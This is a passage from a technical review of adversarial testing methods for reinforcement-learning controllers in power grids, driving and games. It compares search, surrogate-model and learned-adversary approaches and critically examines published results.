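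The laboratory concludes that the controller should work if it is trained separately for each grid. This would be hard for many small utilities. In June 2023, the practical way to do it was to send the grid's details to the laboratory, which trained the controller on its own high-performance computers. Training for one grid would also not cover every change to its layout. The red team could open one switch while closing another, which reroutes power and changes the grid from the one the controller trained on. Operators make similar changes for maintenance, so a grid-specific controller needs training on all the layouts that the grid's switches allow.

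Most of the tools for a direct test existed by the end of the project. The red team could have run the search with the learned controller on, then repeated the strongest attacks with it off and with a controller trained for that grid. Random search with the same number of rollouts would have been the baseline. In the addendum, Siemens listed future work that included using the search to generate training data for the controller. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has since moved on to a successor project, which NRECA's *Tech Insights Project MAGIC* describes as the third in a series that began with solar inverters alone. The new project extends the earlier reinforcement-learning framework and adds methods for detecting attacks early, according to the laboratory's *Mitigation via Analytics for Inverter-Grid Cybersecurity (MAGIC)*.

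## Can evolutionary search and surrogate models find more failures per simulation?

The SPADES tree search planned one attack per run, and swap search improves one attack at a time. A genetic algorithm works on a population of perhaps 50 attacks and combines parts of them. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle. The algorithm scores every candidate, picks the fitter ones as parents, varies them to produce offspring, and keeps the fittest of both groups as the next generation. It needs only a fitness score for each candidate, so it suits black-box simulators and attacks chosen from a list of separate actions.

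For attacks that disable five of 40 devices, the parts could work as follows:

- Encoding. Each attack is a list of five device numbers.
- Selection. The program draws a few attacks at random and takes the fittest as a parent, then repeats this for the second parent.
- Crossover. The child keeps the devices that both parents disable and draws the rest from devices that only one of them disables.
- Mutation. The program occasionally replaces one device in the child with a random one.
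- Archive. The program saves every attack worth reporting in a separate list, so that later generations cannot lose it.

Crossover is useful when attacks contain separate harmful parts. Suppose one parent disables d and e, which back each other up, and the other disables a similar pair, p and q, elsewhere on the grid. A child may inherit both pairs, whereas swap search would have to add p and q one at a time. But if the parents share no devices, only 6 of the 252 possible children contain all four. The algorithm compensates by trying many candidates. A population of 50 over 50 generations requires 2,500 evaluations, or 50,000 rollouts if each evaluation uses 20 scenarios. At one second per rollout, that takes about 14 hours. Much of the research therefore tries to predict fitness without running the simulator.

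### Evolving whole episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues developed STARLA, which applies a genetic algorithm to episodes, or complete recordings of a controller's states and actions. They tested it on two standard benchmark problems. In Cart-Pole, the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and a fault occurs if the cart travels more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb the hill on its right, and a fault occurs if it crosses the left edge.

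Crossover joins the first part of one recording to the last part of another, so both runs must pass through a similar state at the join. STARLA judges similarity by the controller's own estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the controller expects after taking action a in state s. Two states count as the same if

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

where d is a bucket width and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 1, a state with values of 41.2 and 37.8 for its two actions falls in the same group as one with 41.9 and 37.1.

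These groups are also the inputs to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It estimates the probability of a fault from the groups of states that occur in an episode. Its accuracy depends heavily on the bucket width. In Cart-Pole, a width of 0.005 gave 195,073 groups and 63 per cent accuracy, a width of 1 gave 1,035 groups and 97 per cent, and a width of 100 gave only four groups and 77 per cent.

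The search has three goals: a high predicted fault probability, a low total reward, and a small margin between the controller's preferred action and its second choice. The third goal favours episodes in which a small disturbance could change the controller's decision. Selection keeps the best episode for each goal, and the archive stores any episode that passes a threshold on at least one goal. Crossover uses no simulation, but mutation alters one state slightly and simulates the rest of the episode from there. After the search, the program checks the archived episodes by running them.

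In Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes on average, 32 per cent more than the 1,789 that random testing found in the same number of runs (5,441). In Mountain Car, it found 466, 19.5 per cent more than the 390 from random testing, again in the same number of runs (2,948). These figures leave out the 1,500 random runs that supplied the initial population. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted those runs for both methods, the gains fell to 25 and 11 per cent.

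Faults were also very common in these tests. Random testing produced faults in 33 per cent of Cart-Pole runs and 13 per cent of Mountain Car runs, because the standard rewards did little to discourage them. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer in real controllers, so the results provide little evidence about finding rare failures.

The predictor's accuracy didn't carry over to the search either. It classified 97 per cent of ordinary Cart-Pole episodes correctly, but only 44 per cent of the runs in STARLA's budget produced a confirmed fault. Some episodes had entered the archive by meeting another goal, and others were spliced episodes that the controller would not follow. More generally, a search for high predictions tends to collect cases where the prediction is too high.

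Some faults that pass the final check may also depend on false readings. If the controller departs from the recorded action, the program replaces the state the controller observes with the recorded one, and keeps the episode if the controller then takes the recorded action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by showing that the two states were usually close, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 per cent of Cart-Pole departures and 99 per cent of Mountain Car departures. But cosine distance compares only the directions of the two state vectors. A distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, and two stationary cars on the same side of position zero have a distance of zero however far apart they are.

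A second model derived simple rules from STARLA's faulty episodes. One rule describes a cart near the right edge of the track with its pole leaning right. The controller has to push right to keep the pole upright, so the cart leaves the track. That description is more useful to an engineer than the total of 2,367 faulty episodes.

### Starting from a successful run

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, begin by finding out how to succeed. Their search program plays the video game Super Mario Bros. without the controller under test. It tries one action after another, and each time Mario dies it goes back and tries something else, until it completes the level. If outcomes are random, the program repeats each action. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

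log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions,

which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9.

The result is one successful route and a set of boundary states, which are the points on that route where some other action leads to certain death. The tester replays the route up to a boundary state, then hands the game to the controller for 40 steps. A controller with a large set of moves died in about 38 per cent of these tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10 per cent. Handing over slightly before or after a boundary state led to deaths at places where handing over exactly at the boundary had led to none.

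The recorded route continues safely from every boundary state, so a controller that dies there has failed where survival was possible. However, the controller might never reach some of those states by itself, so 38 per cent is not an estimate of how often it dies in normal play.

Tappler and colleagues then searched for other good routes with a genetic algorithm, which software testers call fuzzing. The fitness function rewards progress and speed but gives the most weight to visiting new states. Their printed formula for this last term instead counts old states that a route misses, which is the reverse of their description. They took the best route from each of 50 generations, started each controller at points along these routes, and compared its reward with the reward from continuing the route. From early points in the level, only the controller with the smallest set of moves earned more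 than continuing the route did, and only after long training.

Neither of these searches runs the controller, so the tester can reuse the routes on every new version. The first search took a few minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, compared with several days to train a controller on a cluster. But they cannot concentrate on the weaknesses of a particular controller, whereas STARLA uses its predictor to do so.

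### Searching on a prediction

A surrogate is a learned model that predicts the result of a rollout using less compute than simulating it. The tester trains the surrogate on past runs, uses it to evaluate thousands of candidates from the search, and simulates only the most promising ones. Past runs are often already available, because a controller fails many times while it is learning and the training program logs those failures.

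Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built Indago, a tool that varies the configuration, meaning the conditions at the start of a run. In their parking task, the configuration gives the car's position and heading, the target space, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. A small neural network learns from the training log to predict whether a configuration leads to failure. Indago then alters configurations to raise the predicted chance of failure, using the network's gradient to choose which inputs to change.

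Researchers tested Indago on the parking task, a walking humanoid robot and a simulated self-driving car. It found 50 per cent more failures than an earlier method that draws many random configurations and picks those with the highest predictions. The failing configurations and the controller's behaviour in them were each about three quarters more diverse. Indago uses only valid configurations, meaning those the designers consider solvable, so any failure it finds should be avoidable. In the parking task, for example, no parked car may occupy the target space.

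Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, noted that finding more failures does not mean finding more kinds of failure. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, has two goals: a high predicted chance of failure and a large difference from the tests already chosen. A multi-objective search keeps each candidate unless another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. INDAGO-Nexus then adds one of the remaining candidates to the archive and starts again.

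To count distinct failures, Bartlett and colleagues grouped the failing runs by how the car or robot moved. They ran each tool 50 times and reported medians. In driving, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds of failure, 83 per cent more than Indago's 3. In parking, it found 7 kinds, 40 per cent more than Indago's 5, but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). On the humanoid, each tool found one kind of failure.

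The gain in parking depended on how the program chose among the surviving candidates. It did best when it chose the "knee point", a compromise between diversity and the predicted chance of failure. When it chose the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure, it found only 3 or 4 kinds of failure, fewer than Indago. So adding diversity as a second goal helped only when the final choice also took diversity into account.

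INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure 18 to 67 per cent sooner, but this result is harder to trust. Indago's times barely varied, with the middle half of its parking results spanning 0.03 around a median of 150.53. A fixed time allowance would explain that better than chance discoveries would. Bartlett and colleagues also ran some of the driving tests on a different, considerably faster computer.

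### Predicting how a run unfolds

Indago's surrogate predicts directly from a configuration and does not model the steps of the run. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, uses a world model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and the controller's action. They train this model on every step in the training log, including the controller's decisions. DreamTest can then generate imagined runs from a new configuration without using the simulator or the controller.

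At each step t, the model predicts the probability dₜ that the run ends and the probability yₜ that this ending would be a failure. If Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the run has lasted that long, the score of an imagined run is

S₀d₁y₁ + S₁d₂y₂ + … + Sₜ₋₁dₜyₜ.

Suppose an imagined run has three steps. Its probabilities of ending at each step, if it gets that far, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The overall probabilities of ending at the three steps are then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Weighting the failure predictions by these probabilities gives a score of 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined runs.

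To measure what the imagined runs add, Xu and colleagues replaced them with a simple classifier trained on the same model's representation of the starting configuration. They scored each version on how well it ranked failures above passes, where a random order scores the overall failure rate. Without the imagined runs, the score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in driving but only from 0.210 to 0.205 on the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls. A grid under attack is more like the driving task, since the outcome depends on a long interaction between the controller and its devices.

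The experiments used the same three tasks as the Indago studies, and each method submitted 50 tests to the simulator. The table gives the number of new failures, averaged over ten repetitions. The results for each surrogate use its best search method and the average prediction of ten trained copies of the surrogate.

| Task | DreamTest | Strongest rival | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 0.019 |
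| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 0.10 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 0.005 |

The humanoid result could plausibly be due to chance. The results in the table also depend on the tester knowing which search to use. Ranking 3,000 random configurations by their DreamTest scores worked best in driving, but in parking it found 6.6 new failures, compared with 11.2 for a genetic algorithm using Indago's older type of surrogate.

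### Replays and near-copies

Xu and colleagues counted new failures because the raw totals were misleading. When DreamTest guided a genetic algorithm in the driving task, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed on average, but 33.0 of those were exact replays of roads on which the controller had already failed in training, leaving 3.8 new failures. Ranking fresh roads with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures.

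The replays came from the starting population of recorded failures. DreamTest correctly predicted that those roads were dangerous and gave them high scores, so the search tended to stay near them. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which let the search move further away. One of them found 6.7 new failures with the same genetic algorithm. A more accurate surrogate can therefore lead to fewer new failures if the fitness function does not reward novelty.

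The study's definition of "new" is loose. A failing configuration counts as a replay only if every number in it matches a logged failure to four decimal places, so a failure that differs from a logged one only by 0.001 in a car's starting position would count as new. As written, the rule also compares tests only with the log, not with each other.

To address this, Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by behaviour and counted how many groups each method covered. The result depends on the number of groups, since even a narrow search can cover both if there are only two, so they repeated the count for every number from 2 to 40. When DreamTest ranked fresh configurations, it covered the most groups in nearly every case, though in driving several other methods did better when the groups were few and broad. The genetic algorithm that produced so many replays covered 1.1 groups per run, while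 ranking covered 4.8.

Grouping may separate two identical crashes because one happened later, since both Xu and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues pad shorter runs with zeros. Neither team checked whether different groups correspond to different faults in the controller.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

All the methods in the DreamTest comparison ran 50 tests in the simulator, but they needed different amounts of computation. Training one DreamTest model for the parking task took about 20 minutes, so ten took over three hours if trained one after another. The search and its 50 tests took another 30 to 60 minutes. Random testing found 0.5 new failures in 50 parking runs, so it would need about 1,450 runs to match DreamTest's 14.5. If each run takes less than about ten seconds, random testing would find that many failures sooner. For a tester who reuses the trained models, this threshold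 drops to about two seconds.

The simulation count also leaves out the training log, which held 5,099 episodes for the parking task. These needed no extra simulation because the controller had already been trained. If the tester had to produce them, a failure rate of 1.4 per cent would yield about 70 failures before the search began. Methods that start without a log are therefore at a large disadvantage in a 50-run comparison. The comparison is fair for the controller's developers, who have the log, but not for an outside tester without it.

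Logged results also go out of date as the controller improves. Xu and colleagues repeated most of the parking episodes with the finished controller, and well over half of the recorded failures now passed. About 10 per cent of the driving results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. If a tool's accuracy is measured against the old labels, the score partly reflects how well it predicts mistakes that the finished controller no longer makes.

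### Applying these methods to adversary actions

Indago, INDAGO-Nexus and DreamTest vary the start of a run, STARLA varies recorded episodes, and Tappler and colleagues vary the point at which the controller takes over. None of these tools selects from a list of harmful events. A tester who wants to vary action sets will usually have no suitable log, because most controllers train without an adversary. The tester then has to use some of their own rollouts to train the surrogate.

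Suppose the tester simulates 1,000 random attacks, each on five of 40 devices. Each attack contains 10 of the 780 possible pairs and 10 of the 9,880 possible triples, so each pair occurs about 13 times and each triple about once. A surrogate could learn from these simulations which pairs are dangerous together, but its predictions for most triples would be guesses. A surrogate that adds up the effects of single devices would need less data, but it would miss every pair of devices that back each other up.

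The surrogate could still save many rollouts if the tester used it only to screen candidates. In a round of swap search, the tester could simulate only the 20 swaps with the best predictions out of 175, which would cut the rollouts from 3,500 to 400. The tester can add those results to the training data after every round, which corrects the surrogate where its predictions were too high. However, screening may remove the best swap if it involves a combination that is missing from the training data.

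What the surrogate predicts also matters more here than in the parking task, where the validity rules are meant to keep every test solvable. A surrogate trained on loss alone will lead the search to attacks that no controller could counter. Training it on the reference gap helps avoid this but takes twice as many rollouts.

Exact replays are easy to detect because action sets contain no decimals, but raw failure counts can be even more misleading than in driving. If disabling d and e together causes a blackout regardless of what else happens, then all 8,436 sets of five that contain both will cause a blackout for the same reason. Before counting, the tester should shrink each attack to a minimal set, as Eppstein and Hines did with line outages.

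Multi-objective search can be used here to maximise damage while minimising the number of actions. The tester then gets the most damaging attack found for each number of actions, without having to choose that number in advance. This doesn't ensure variety, because trade-offs between goals are separate from differences in behaviour, as Dong and colleagues point out. They describe quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate in each of many categories. On the voltage grid, the categories could combine the type of harm (high voltage, low voltage or oscillation) with the part of the grid where it occurs. A weak attack in an empty category would then be kept even if attacks in other categories were much stronger.

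A fair test would give random search, swap search and a surrogate-guided genetic algorithm the same number of rollouts, such as 3,000. If training the surrogate uses 1,000 of them, its search gets the other 2,000. The tester would repeat each method at least ten times and count the distinct minimal sets above a fixed reference gap, rather than report percentiles as in the SPADES tests.

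## When is an adversary that reacts stronger than a fixed set of actions?

Most of the searches described so far choose all of the adversary's actions before the run starts. To find a good reactive adversary, the tester can train one with reinforcement learning, treating the controller as part of the adversary's environment.

### Turning the attack into a training problem

The training has five steps:

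1. Freeze the controller, so that its policy no longer changes.
2. At each moment of decision, show the adversary the state of the system and let it pick an action from the menu or wait.
3. Apply that action, let the controller respond, and advance the simulator.
4. Give the adversary the negative of the controller's reward.
5. After a batch of rollouts, shift the adversary's policy towards the actions that earned it more, and repeat from step 2.

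Freezing the controller's policy π keeps the adversary's environment stable. The probability of reaching state s′ from state s is P(s′ | s, π(s), b), where b is the adversary's action. With π fixed, this depends only on s and b, as standard training methods assume. If the attack has a budget, the adversary also needs to see how much is left, because the best action with one move remaining may differ from the best with five.

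An adversary trained this way maximises the raw loss, so it can learn attacks that no controller could survive. Scoring it on the reference gap is awkward because "the same attack" could mean replaying the recorded actions against the reference controller or letting the adversary react afresh to that controller. Replaying keeps the events identical and is closer to the gap defined for action sets.

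### How much reacting can add

Suppose half of all afternoons on the voltage grid are sunny and half are cloudy, and the adversary may disable one device. These are invented fitness values:

| Disabled device | Sunny | Cloudy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar inverter | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Battery | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Whichever does more harm that day | 8 | 7 | **7.5** |

Either fixed choice averages 5, while an adversary that looks at the sky first averages 7.5. In general,

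average over w of [max over b of F(b, w)] ≥ max over b of [average over w of F(b, w)].

A reactive adversary is no stronger than a fixed set of actions if one action is best in every scenario. The same is true if there is only one scenario and both the simulator and the controller are deterministic, because the tester can record what the adversary did and replay it as a timed schedule with exactly the same loss. Reacting therefore helps only when runs differ in ways that the adversary can observe and that change which action is best.

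The inequality applies to the best possible adversary, and training may not find it. In one test in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two possible actions, Kujur let an adversary remove an option in only three of the player's six decision situations. The player's average reward was −0.19 with random removal, −0.22 with a learned adversary and −0.29 with a simple ranking. That ranking scores each situation by

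how often it occurs × how much reward the player loses if forced to take the other action.

The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the learned adversary was trained only briefly. Still, the result is a reason for testers to include a greedy choice whenever they evaluate a learned adversary.

### Attacking competition-winning grid controllers

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked controllers from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated transmission grid. These controllers can change how lines connect inside substations and adjust generator output. Two of them, the KAIST and PARL agents, had won competitions in 2020. The small test grid has 14 buses, and the larger ones have 36 substations and 59 lines. A run lasts 864 five-minute steps,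 or three days, unless a blackout ends it sooner.

The adversary could disconnect a line once every 50 steps (about four hours), choosing from only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues left out lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which removes some of the attacks that no controller could counter. They compared the learned adversary with one that picked lines at random and one that favoured lines carrying more power, a method from Omnes and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. The table gives the number of steps before a blackout or the end of the run, averaged over ten test scenarios.

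| Adversary | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, larger grid | PARL, another larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | **160** | **35** | **7** |

The learned adversary did the most harm in every column, and its advantage was largest against the PARL controller. Pan and colleagues scaled reward so that a controller that takes no action on an unattacked grid scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. On the larger grid, random attacks lowered the KAIST controller's reward from 41.2 to −67.6 and the learned adversary lowered it to −80.8, so random attacks caused 89 per cent of the drop that the learned adversary did. Attacks that favoured loaded lines were not consistently more harmful than random ones, and they did clearly less harm to the PARL controller.

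The comparison shows that learning beats random choice, but not that reacting beats a fixed attack. Pan and colleagues report that one attack by the learned adversary was enough to cause a blackout in most runs. On the larger grids, its runs ended on average before the 50-step interval allowed a second attack. An adversary that acts once has little use for reacting, except to choose the line according to the state of the grid at that moment. A sixth of 59 lines is about ten, so a tester could disconnect each of them in turn in all ten scenarios with about 100 rollouts. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the single worst line did nearly as much harm as the neural network. If it did, the engineers would have the same finding in a much simpler form.

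### Using the adversary on other controllers

They also tested whether an adversary trained against one controller could harm others. The other two controllers were the NANYANG agent, which came third in one of the competitions, and the D3QN agent, a baseline supplied with the competition software. The table gives average rewards on the same larger grid.

| Adversary trained against | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
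|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47.9 | 2.7 | −80.5 |
| KAIST | **−81.7** | **−64.9** | −91.2 |
| NANYANG | −49.2 | −50.6 | −92.2 |
| D3QN | −23.1 | −6.8 | **−94.1** |

The adversary trained against the KAIST controller harmed all three controllers, and Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned which lines are critical. The adversary trained against the D3QN controller was much weaker against the other controllers. The D3QN controller loses the grid after 128 steps even without an attack, so an adversary gains little by choosing its attacks well against it. A tester without access to a company's controller could therefore train an adversary against a substitute, provided the substitute is good.

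The NANYANG column also shows that training an adversary directly against a controller can fail to find the strongest attack. The adversary trained against the NANYANG controller lowered the controller's reward to −50.6, while the one trained against the KAIST controller lowered it to −64.9. The damage done by a learned adversary is therefore a lower limit on what an adversary with the same powers could do.

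The ranking of the KAIST and NANYANG controllers under attack depends on whether the tester counts operating costs or only blackouts. Pan and colleagues conclude that the KAIST controller is more brittle, although it performs better without attacks, citing its lower reward under the adversary trained against the D3QN controller (−23.1 against −6.8). But the KAIST controller kept the grid running slightly longer under that adversary, for 444 steps compared with 409.

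### Retraining the winner

In the last experiment, Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST controller for 100 rounds without attacks and then for another 100 against one of the three adversaries, whose policy stayed fixed. They then measured how many steps each version survived:

| Retrained against | No attack | Random | Favouring loaded lines | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
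| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | **864** | **308** | **419** | **333** |

Only retraining against the learned adversary brought a large improvement, and it also helped against the other two adversaries. The controllers retrained against the simpler adversaries had the same number of extra rounds, so extra training alone cannot explain the improvement. The controller retrained against the learned adversary also finished every run when there was no attack.

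The result in the last column is less certain because Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the retrained controller. The 333 steps measure only its defence against the adversary it was retrained against, and a new one might find other lines to cut.

Comparing the original controller with the retrained one also shows that many of the original's early blackouts were avoidable on that grid. Under the learned adversary, the retrained controller survived for nearly 28 hours on average, compared with about four for the original. In one example, the line between stations 9 and 10 went out under both controllers. The original let another line overload and soon had a blackout, while the retrained one redistributed the power and kept the grid running.

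### Grid tests in 2025 and 2026

Several later grid studies use simpler opponents. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent disconnects a random line from a fixed list and then must wait before attacking again. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, use perturbation agents that alter what a controller observes but not the grid itself. A survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), confirms in its own experiments that learned controllers still struggle against current opponents. It also notes that losing certain lines leaves the network almost inoperable, which is why some researchers restrict the list of targets.

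*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) reports a controller that did much better, completing 189 of 208 held-out scenarios in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge. The controller relies mainly on optimisation and short forward simulations, and its learned components brought no statistically detectable benefit. It also gains from a benchmark rule that cancels an attack in a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already disconnected, so it can prevent attacks by disconnecting such a line itself.

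Opening a line also removes a spare path for the power. The study acknowledges that an attacker able to switch to another target could exploit this. Running a reactive adversary without the cancellation rule would test this directly, and it might well lower the completion rate. Until someone does so, the 189 completions are evidence of skill under that benchmark's rules but little evidence of skill against an adversary that adapts.

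### Spreading a budget over time and actuators

Tampering with a controller's commands gives the adversary more to decide, because it can choose which actuator to disturb, how strongly and when. The adversary that planned its budget over several steps in the 2019 study by Lee and colleagues does not train a policy. It works as follows:

1. Copy the controller and the simulator, and run the copy a few steps ahead.
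2. At each of those steps, use the controller's neural network to find the change in the command that lowers expected reward most.
3. Scale the changes down until together they fit the remaining budget.
4. Apply only the first change to the real run, subtract its size from the budget, and plan again from the new state.

This adversary reacts by replanning after every step. Lee and colleagues chose it over a trained adversary because it needs less computation to produce attacks during a run. However, it requires full access to the controller and a synchronised copy of the simulator. If that copy uses the same random seed, as theirs did, the adversary can see random events before they happen, which no real adversary could do.

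The experiments used a simulated lunar lander with one command for up and down and another for left and right. With a total budget of 3 over five steps, the planning adversary lowered the lander's reward, while the same budget spread evenly had little effect. At larger budgets, both attacks did severe damage and the advantage of planning shrank. Looking further ahead did not help by itself, because the same budget then had to cover more steps.

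In most runs, the adversary put more of its budget into the up-and-down command. In one run, the lander touched the ground and then took off again. From about step 270, the adversary left the sideways command alone and kept the craft hovering, which burned fuel and lowered the reward further. An engineer can identify a weak actuator directly from such a record, without interpreting a second neural network.

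### Learning from the controller's outputs

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to see inside the controller. The adversary learns by trying disturbances on a working copy of it. The adversary tries to steer a simulated robot to a place it has chosen, while the controller tries to reach its own goal. At each step, the adversary's reward is the distance the robot moved closer to the adversary's goal, with a penalty if the robot reaches the controller's goal.

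One version of the adversary saw the controller's inputs and outputs, and the other saw only the outputs and the distance to its own goal. In runs of 1,000 steps with a simple robot, the adversary reached its goal 6.2 times per run with the full information and 11.1 times with the reduced information. With a car-like robot, the figures were 1.5 and 5.5. Extra information cannot weaken the best possible adversary, which could ignore it, so the difference must come from training. Only two of five training runs for the simple robot reached high rewards with the full information, compared with four of five with the reduced information. Kujur found the opposite in Leduc poker, where the adversary did more harm when it could see the player's private card. A tester should therefore try more than one set of observations before concluding that a controller resists learned attacks.

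Across 20 training runs with the car-like robot, controllers that often gave commands at the limits of their range were also harder to steer away from their goals. But constant switching between extremes wears out physical equipment, so this is not a simple way to make controllers safer. Lee and colleagues also tried three ways of training controllers against the adversary. Continuing to train an already competent controller halved the adversary's success rate, while training a controller from scratch brought no improvement, whether the adversary was already trained or learning alongside it. Pan and colleagues likewise found that starting from a trained controller helped greatly.

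They expect that a significantly retrained controller would require a new adversary, but did not test this. Pan's transfer results do not clearly contradict this expectation, because losing a transmission line strains the grid under any controller, whereas the effect of a disturbance added to a command depends on the command the controller gives.

### Tampering while the controller is still learning

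Research on command tampering also uses tree search, but for another purpose. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, attack a controller during its training. When the learner picks an action outside the range the attacker wants, the attacker replaces it with a very bad one. The poor result counts against the action the learner chose, so its policy gradually moves towards the one the attacker prefers. To find the most harmful replacement, the search tree divides the range of possible actions into halves, then divides the parts that look worst again.

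After training under this attack, between 71 and over 99 per cent of the controllers' actions fell within the attacker's chosen range, depending on the task and the learning method. The attack corrupts learning rather than testing a finished controller, so these percentages do not measure how a frozen policy would perform under tampering. The halving scheme could still help testers whose adversary's actions are continuous, such as the size of a change to an inverter's setting.

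### Removing the controller's options

In a separate Kuhn poker experiment with no such limit on situations, Kujur compared a learned adversary that removes one of the player's options beforehand with one that replaces the player's chosen action afterwards. Both adversaries had the same amount of training and the same information. The player's average reward was −0.02 without an attack, −0.24 with replacement and −1.01 with removal. Kujur attributes the fourfold difference to the player still being able to choose under replacement but not under removal.

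That explanation is doubtful for this game. The game has only two actions, so replacing every "bet" with a "pass" forces the same move as removing "bet". As Kujur describes the two adversaries, the one that replaces actions could have copied the one that removes them and done the same harm during play. The gap may therefore come more from how each adversary trained, or from what the player learned under each attack, than from how strong each adversary could be.

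The player also kept learning during these attacks, and Kujur measured the effect of this in Leduc poker. The player's reward was 0.05 without an attack, −0.58 when the removals began only after training had finished, and −2.65 when the player kept training under the attack. During that continued training, the opponent, which shares the same learning program, can learn to exploit the player's forced moves. The attack did less than a quarter as much damage to the player that had stopped learning, which is the case that matters for testing. An adversary trained specifically against the finished player might do more damage.

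Another experiment, in Leduc poker, gives clearer support for choosing where to attack. Removing options at random in about 65 situations lowered the player's reward to −1.03, while learned removal in the same number of situations lowered it to −2.32. This fits the earlier board-game result, where removing the same move everywhere did almost nothing. But a table of which option to remove in each situation is already a reactive policy, and it is easy to read if the game is small.

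### Choosing what to reward

A learned adversary tends to find one kind of failure and repeat it. To avoid this, *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate adversary for each kind of driving accident. The adversary controls two or three cars around the car under test. For each accident type, a language model (GPT-4o) writes six candidate reward functions in code. The researchers train adversaries on all six, and a person watches videos of the resulting accidents and selects the best function. The code can also define a fair attack, for example by limiting how sharply the other cars may steer and by checking that the tested car was at fault.

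The selected function may still reward the wrong accidents. In one case, 62 per cent of the recorded runs contained only accidents that did not count as failures of the tested car. Qiu and colleagues therefore train a second reward model on pairs of runs, one with the intended accident and one without. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two runs, the probability it assigns to preferring the first is

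e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training makes the intended accident more likely. In a highway test with a learned driving policy and three adversary cars, it raised the share of runs with a left-lane-change accident in which the tested car was at fault from 32 to 89 per cent.

The full method had a higher rate than an earlier method with a single hand-written reward in 31 of 36 combinations of road, accident type, driving policy and number of adversary cars. The hand-written reward did better in four of the roundabout combinations. In one of these, it caused at-fault rear-end collisions in 13.9 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the full method. Qiu and colleagues' claim that their method consistently has the highest rates is therefore too strong.

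The comparison also favours Qiu and colleagues' method because it trains a separate adversary for each of three accident types, while the older method's single adversary has to spread its successes over all three. In one highway test, the older method caused left-lane-change accidents in 34 per cent of runs and right-lane-change accidents in 40 per cent. Together, these rates show a fairly effective adversary, but each looks poor next to the new method's 100 and 95 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also claim greater diversity, but the three accident types they counted are the same three they trained adversaries to cause. The result therefore shows good coverage of a known list, but not whether the method would find an unlisted type of failure.

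### Cost, readability and replay

Training an adversary can take as long as training the controller. In the 2020 study by Lee and colleagues, each took five million steps, and Qiu and colleagues used ten million for every adversary. On the voltage grid, with 20 decisions per rollout, five million steps would be 250,000 rollouts, or nearly three days at one second each. Ten rounds of swap search take about ten hours. A trained adversary can attack new scenarios without another search, which partly makes up for the training time if the tester has many scenarios. Total training time rises, however, if each new version of the controller needs its own adversary.

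A fixed set is also easier to report. An engineer can see what to inspect from "disable these two batteries and this capacitor bank", but not from a neural network's weights. The tester can make a learned adversary more readable by recording which actions it takes and under what conditions, then fitting a few simple rules to the record. Those rules need their own rollouts, because they may do less harm than the network they imitate.

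To reproduce a reactive attack, another team needs the adversary's policy, the exact observations it receives, the controller version and the random seeds. For a fixed set or schedule, the team needs only the list of actions and the scenario. Recording every action of the reactive adversary as a schedule makes its attacks nearly as easy to share. The tester can also use these schedules to measure how much reacting helps, by replaying each one in the other scenarios and comparing the schedule with the highest average fitness to the reactive adversary in the same scenarios. If their fitness is similar, the schedule can replace the reactive adversary in later tests.

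## Do the attacks found hold beyond the scenarios that produced them?

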